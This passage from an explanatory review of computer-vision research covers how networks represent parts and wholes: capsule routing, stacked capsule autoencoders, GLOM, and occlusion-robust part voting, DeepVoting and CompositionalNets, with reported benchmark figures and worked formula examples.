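Mitterreiter and colleagues also replaced routing by agreement with fixed, equal shares. They report that this improved accuracy, but their figures support the claim only for digits. On the digits of affNIST, equal shares were more accurate in all 21 networks listed, and the best network reached 92% with them and 88% with routing. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, equal shares were not more accurate in any of the 21 networks listed, and in a few deeper ones accuracy fell to between 13% and 21%. So CapsNet's resistance to distortion probably does not come from routing, although routing does seem to help on photographs.

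The size of the original design is another obstacle. Its routing layer has 1.5 million weights for MNIST but would need about 44 billion for ImageNet photographs. The best ImageNet result that Mitterreiter and colleagues found for any capsule network was 60.1%, compared with 90.0% for a convolutional network. The capsule result came from a 2019 design with a different kind of routing.

This is strong evidence against the claim that routing by agreement produces trees of parts by itself, but it has two limitations. To keep the networks manageable, the researchers replaced the original's 1,152 local capsules with far fewer capsules that each cover the whole image, and these are less likely to specialise in a part. They also did not compare capsules with labelled parts, so their tests show that the links do not behave like a tree but do not show what each capsule detects.

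Later work has not solved the problem of linking parts to the right wholes. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that the routing procedure converges, but it can do so without finding the right links.

### Capsules without routing

Two later designs drop routing by agreement. In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues (2019) train a network to represent an image as a set of parts, and then to represent the parts as a few objects. In the first stage, the network predicts which of its learned part templates are present and in what poses, and learns to reconstruct the image by arranging them. In the second stage, a few object capsules learn to reproduce the poses of the parts.

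*An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (2020) describes how a stacked capsule autoencoder represents each part with six numbers for its pose, a probability of being present and some further attributes. A set transformer, a network that takes in an unordered collection of vectors, combines the parts into objects.

This design makes arrangement part of the training objective. If an object capsule predicts the tail where the head should be, the reconstruction of the poses gets worse. Kosiorek and colleagues trained the network without labels, then used the object capsules to sort images into categories. They reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST but only 55% on photographs of house numbers, even though both sets of images contain only digits. Both results were the best for unsupervised classification at the time.

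Hinton then proposed GLOM, an idea without a working system, in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021). It addresses the problem that every image needs a different tree of parts and wholes, but a network cannot set aside new units for each tree's nodes.

GLOM represents a node by a vector that many locations in the image share. Each location has one vector for each level of the hierarchy. In a photograph of two dogs, all the locations on the first dog's face would have the same vector at the level of parts. At the level of objects, they would share a vector with that dog's legs and tail but not with the second dog. Comparing the object vectors of a face and a tail would show whether they belong to the same dog.

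*Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) built a small version of GLOM, called eGLOM, that works on arrangements of ellipses, a much simpler task than finding the parts of a dog in a photograph. In 2024, Modi and Rawat described a more ambitious candidate, the asynchronous perception machine. According to *Modern GLOM* (2026), that system could reproduce the final outputs of another network, but its developers assumed that the inner layers of a transformer already encode parts and wholes, without examining this closely.

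As of September 2026, *Modern GLOM* still describes an implementation as elusive. It turns Hinton's ideas into engineering constraints that a future system could satisfy.

### Visible parts that vote for hidden ones

The compositional approach starts from a more practical problem, occlusion. If a hedge hides a car's front wheel, a wheel filter has nothing to respond to, but the headlight above the hedge still indicates where the wheel must be.

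In *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2017) locate parts using votes from visual concepts, the clusters of response patterns described earlier. From photographs with marked parts, the method learns how much a match with each visual concept increases the chance that a given part is nearby, and where that part usually lies relative to the concept. The possible offsets form a 15 by 15 grid that extends about 120 pixels in each direction.

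For an offset Δp, the vote is

0.3 · log(F⁺/F⁻) + 0.7 · log(Fr(Δp)/U).

F⁺ and F⁻ describe how often a match this close occurs with and without the part nearby. Fr(Δp) is the frequency of the offset in the training photographs, and U is the average frequency over all offsets. Suppose a headlight match is 20 times as common near a wheel as elsewhere, and wheels lie at a certain offset from the match four times as often as average. The vote for a wheel at that offset is then 0.3 × 3.00 + 0.7 × 1.39 = 1.87.

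The method adds up the votes of 45 visual concepts for each part. It replaces negative votes with zero, so a hidden headlight adds nothing to the wheel's score but does not reduce it. In an ordinary weighted sum, missing evidence can lower the score.

The researchers tested the voting method on six kinds of vehicle with over 100 marked parts. They trained it only on unobstructed vehicles, then pasted two to four unrelated objects over the vehicles in the test photographs. For comparison, they trained Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that proposes boxes and classifies the contents of each. Without obstructions, voting had an average AP of 53.1 and Faster R-CNN 58.0. In the hardest case, with 60–80% of the vehicle covered, voting was only slightly better, with 20.1 against 19.2.

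### DeepVoting

*DeepVoting* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017) turned the voting procedure into two network layers and trained them together. The first layer has 256 filters that act as visual concepts. The second has one 15 by 15 filter for each part, whose weights encode which concepts should appear where. During training, the network drops half of the concept responses at random, so it has to find parts from incomplete evidence.

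The table gives average AP for the same vehicles. DeepVoting+ also learns from the surroundings of the vehicle, as Faster R-CNN does here.

| Share of vehicle covered | Earlier voting method | Faster R-CNN | DeepVoting | DeepVoting+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| 20–40% | 38.0 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| 40–60% | 28.6 | 35.0 | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| 60–80% | 20.1 | 23.0 | 31.6 | 35.2 |

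Faster R-CNN scores much higher here than in the earlier study, probably because the researchers now trained it on full photographs rather than cropped vehicles. The earlier voting method scores lower than this stronger version at every level of obstruction. DeepVoting+ scores about the same as Faster R-CNN on unobstructed vehicles and 12 points higher on the most heavily covered ones, although both methods lose more than half of their score when vehicles are that heavily covered.

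Zhang and colleagues tested whether Faster R-CNN failed only because it proposed too few boxes. Adding the correct boxes to its proposals raised its score on the most heavily covered vehicles only from 23.0 to 24.2, so the detector mainly had trouble recognising what was in the boxes.

In one example, DeepVoting located a licence plate that a bird completely covered. The windscreen and other visible pieces make this a reasonable inference, but a high score for "licence plate" no longer means that the plate is visible.

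Fixed offsets also suit vehicles better than animals. From the side, a car's headlight is always in about the same place relative to its wheel, whereas a dog's tail can point up, down or sideways. The researchers left animals for future work. The method needs every object to be at the same scale, so a separate network first estimates the object's size.

### A model of what hides the object

DeepVoting detects parts but does not classify the object. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020) describes CompositionalNets, which classify an object by comparing the whole arrangement of responses with a model of each category. These models replace the fully connected layers at the end of an ordinary network.

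At each position p, the model for category y gives the likelihood of the observed response vector f:

E_p = Σₖ α_{p,k,y} · exp(σₖ μₖ·f)/Z(σₖ).

Each μₖ is the centre of a cluster of response patterns, much like a visual concept. The exponential is large when f points in the same direction as μₖ, and Z is a normalising constant. The weight α_{p,k,y} measures how strongly we expect pattern k at position p for category y, such as a tyre at the lower left of a car. Each category has several such models, one for each typical viewpoint.

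A second model describes things that might cover the object. It learns from photographs without any of the target objects, and it has no expectations about position, because a hedge or a pedestrian can be anywhere. If O_p is its likelihood at position p, the score for a category and viewpoint is

Σ_p max(E_p, O_p).

Suppose a photograph shows a car with a hedge in front of one wheel. At the windscreen, headlight and wheel, the car model gives 5, 4 and 0.5, and the bus model gives 1, 1 and 0.5. The occluder model gives 2 at all three. The network uses the higher of the object and occluder values at each position, so the car scores 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 and the bus scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The hidden wheel adds the same amount to both, so the decision depends on the visible parts. The network also marks the wheel's position as covered.

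Training uses category labels but no part labels. One loss term rewards correct categories, while others keep the cluster centres close to real response vectors and fit the expected arrangement of parts. The arrangement term ignores positions that the network has marked as covered, so the network does not learn a hedge covering a car as part of the car.

Kortylewski and colleagues tested the networks on vehicles with pasted obstructions, at the same levels as in the voting studies, and on photographs of vehicles partly hidden by real objects. They report that CompositionalNets outperformed ordinary networks by a large margin on covered vehicles, even when the training images included no covered vehicles. Ordinary networks trained with patches masked out still did much worse on covered vehicles than on fully visible ones.

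TDAPNet, an earlier network designed to mask out covered regions, did well when the covering objects were pasted into the image but poorly when they were real. The voting studies used only pasted objects, so their results may not carry over fully to ordinary photographs.

In a longer article with the same main title, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the tests to two more backbones, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt, and to non-vehicle objects from ImageNet. CompositionalNets again did better than the ordinary versions. With these backbones, some of the robustness came from features that changed little when something covered the object, so explicitly locating the obstruction explained only part of the improvement.

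The longer article also compares CompositionalNets to And-Or graphs, an older way to describe objects. An "and" node requires several parts together, and an "or" node allows a choice between arrangements. A CompositionalNet has only two such levels, one where parts combine into a view of the object and one where any of the views can match. It represents where the parts of a car are, but it has no deeper levels where, for example, a hub and a tyre first form a wheel.

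In 2019, Wu and Song built a deeper And-Or graph into Faster R-CNN. For each detected object, the system selects the best-fitting arrangement of regions, without any part labels. NC State's *New Framework Makes AI Systems More Transparent Without Sacrificing Performance* reports that this did not make detection slower or less accurate. Wu acknowledges that the explanations are only qualitative, so the system shows which regions it selected but not how much confidence to place in them.

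### Arrangement in recent networks

Some recent networks, such as the vision transformers that did best on the visual anagrams, seem to use the arrangement of parts without capsules or an explicit model of positions. Transformers combine information through self-attention, which resembles routing in some ways. Mitterreiter and colleagues point out a difference that may explain why self-attention trains better. In routing, each lower capsule divides its output among the higher ones, so a higher capsule can receive almost no input and become inactive. This doesn't happen in self-attention, because each receiving vector divides its attention among the senders and so always gets a full share of input. Self-attention also needs far less memory.

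Self-attention is not designed to build a tree of parts. *Modern GLOM* mentions a recent suggestion that attention across the whole image prevents part-whole hierarchies from emerging and even inverts them. A transformer that passes the anagram test must be sensitive to how the pieces fit together, but it doesn't have to represent a face and a tail as parts of the same dog.
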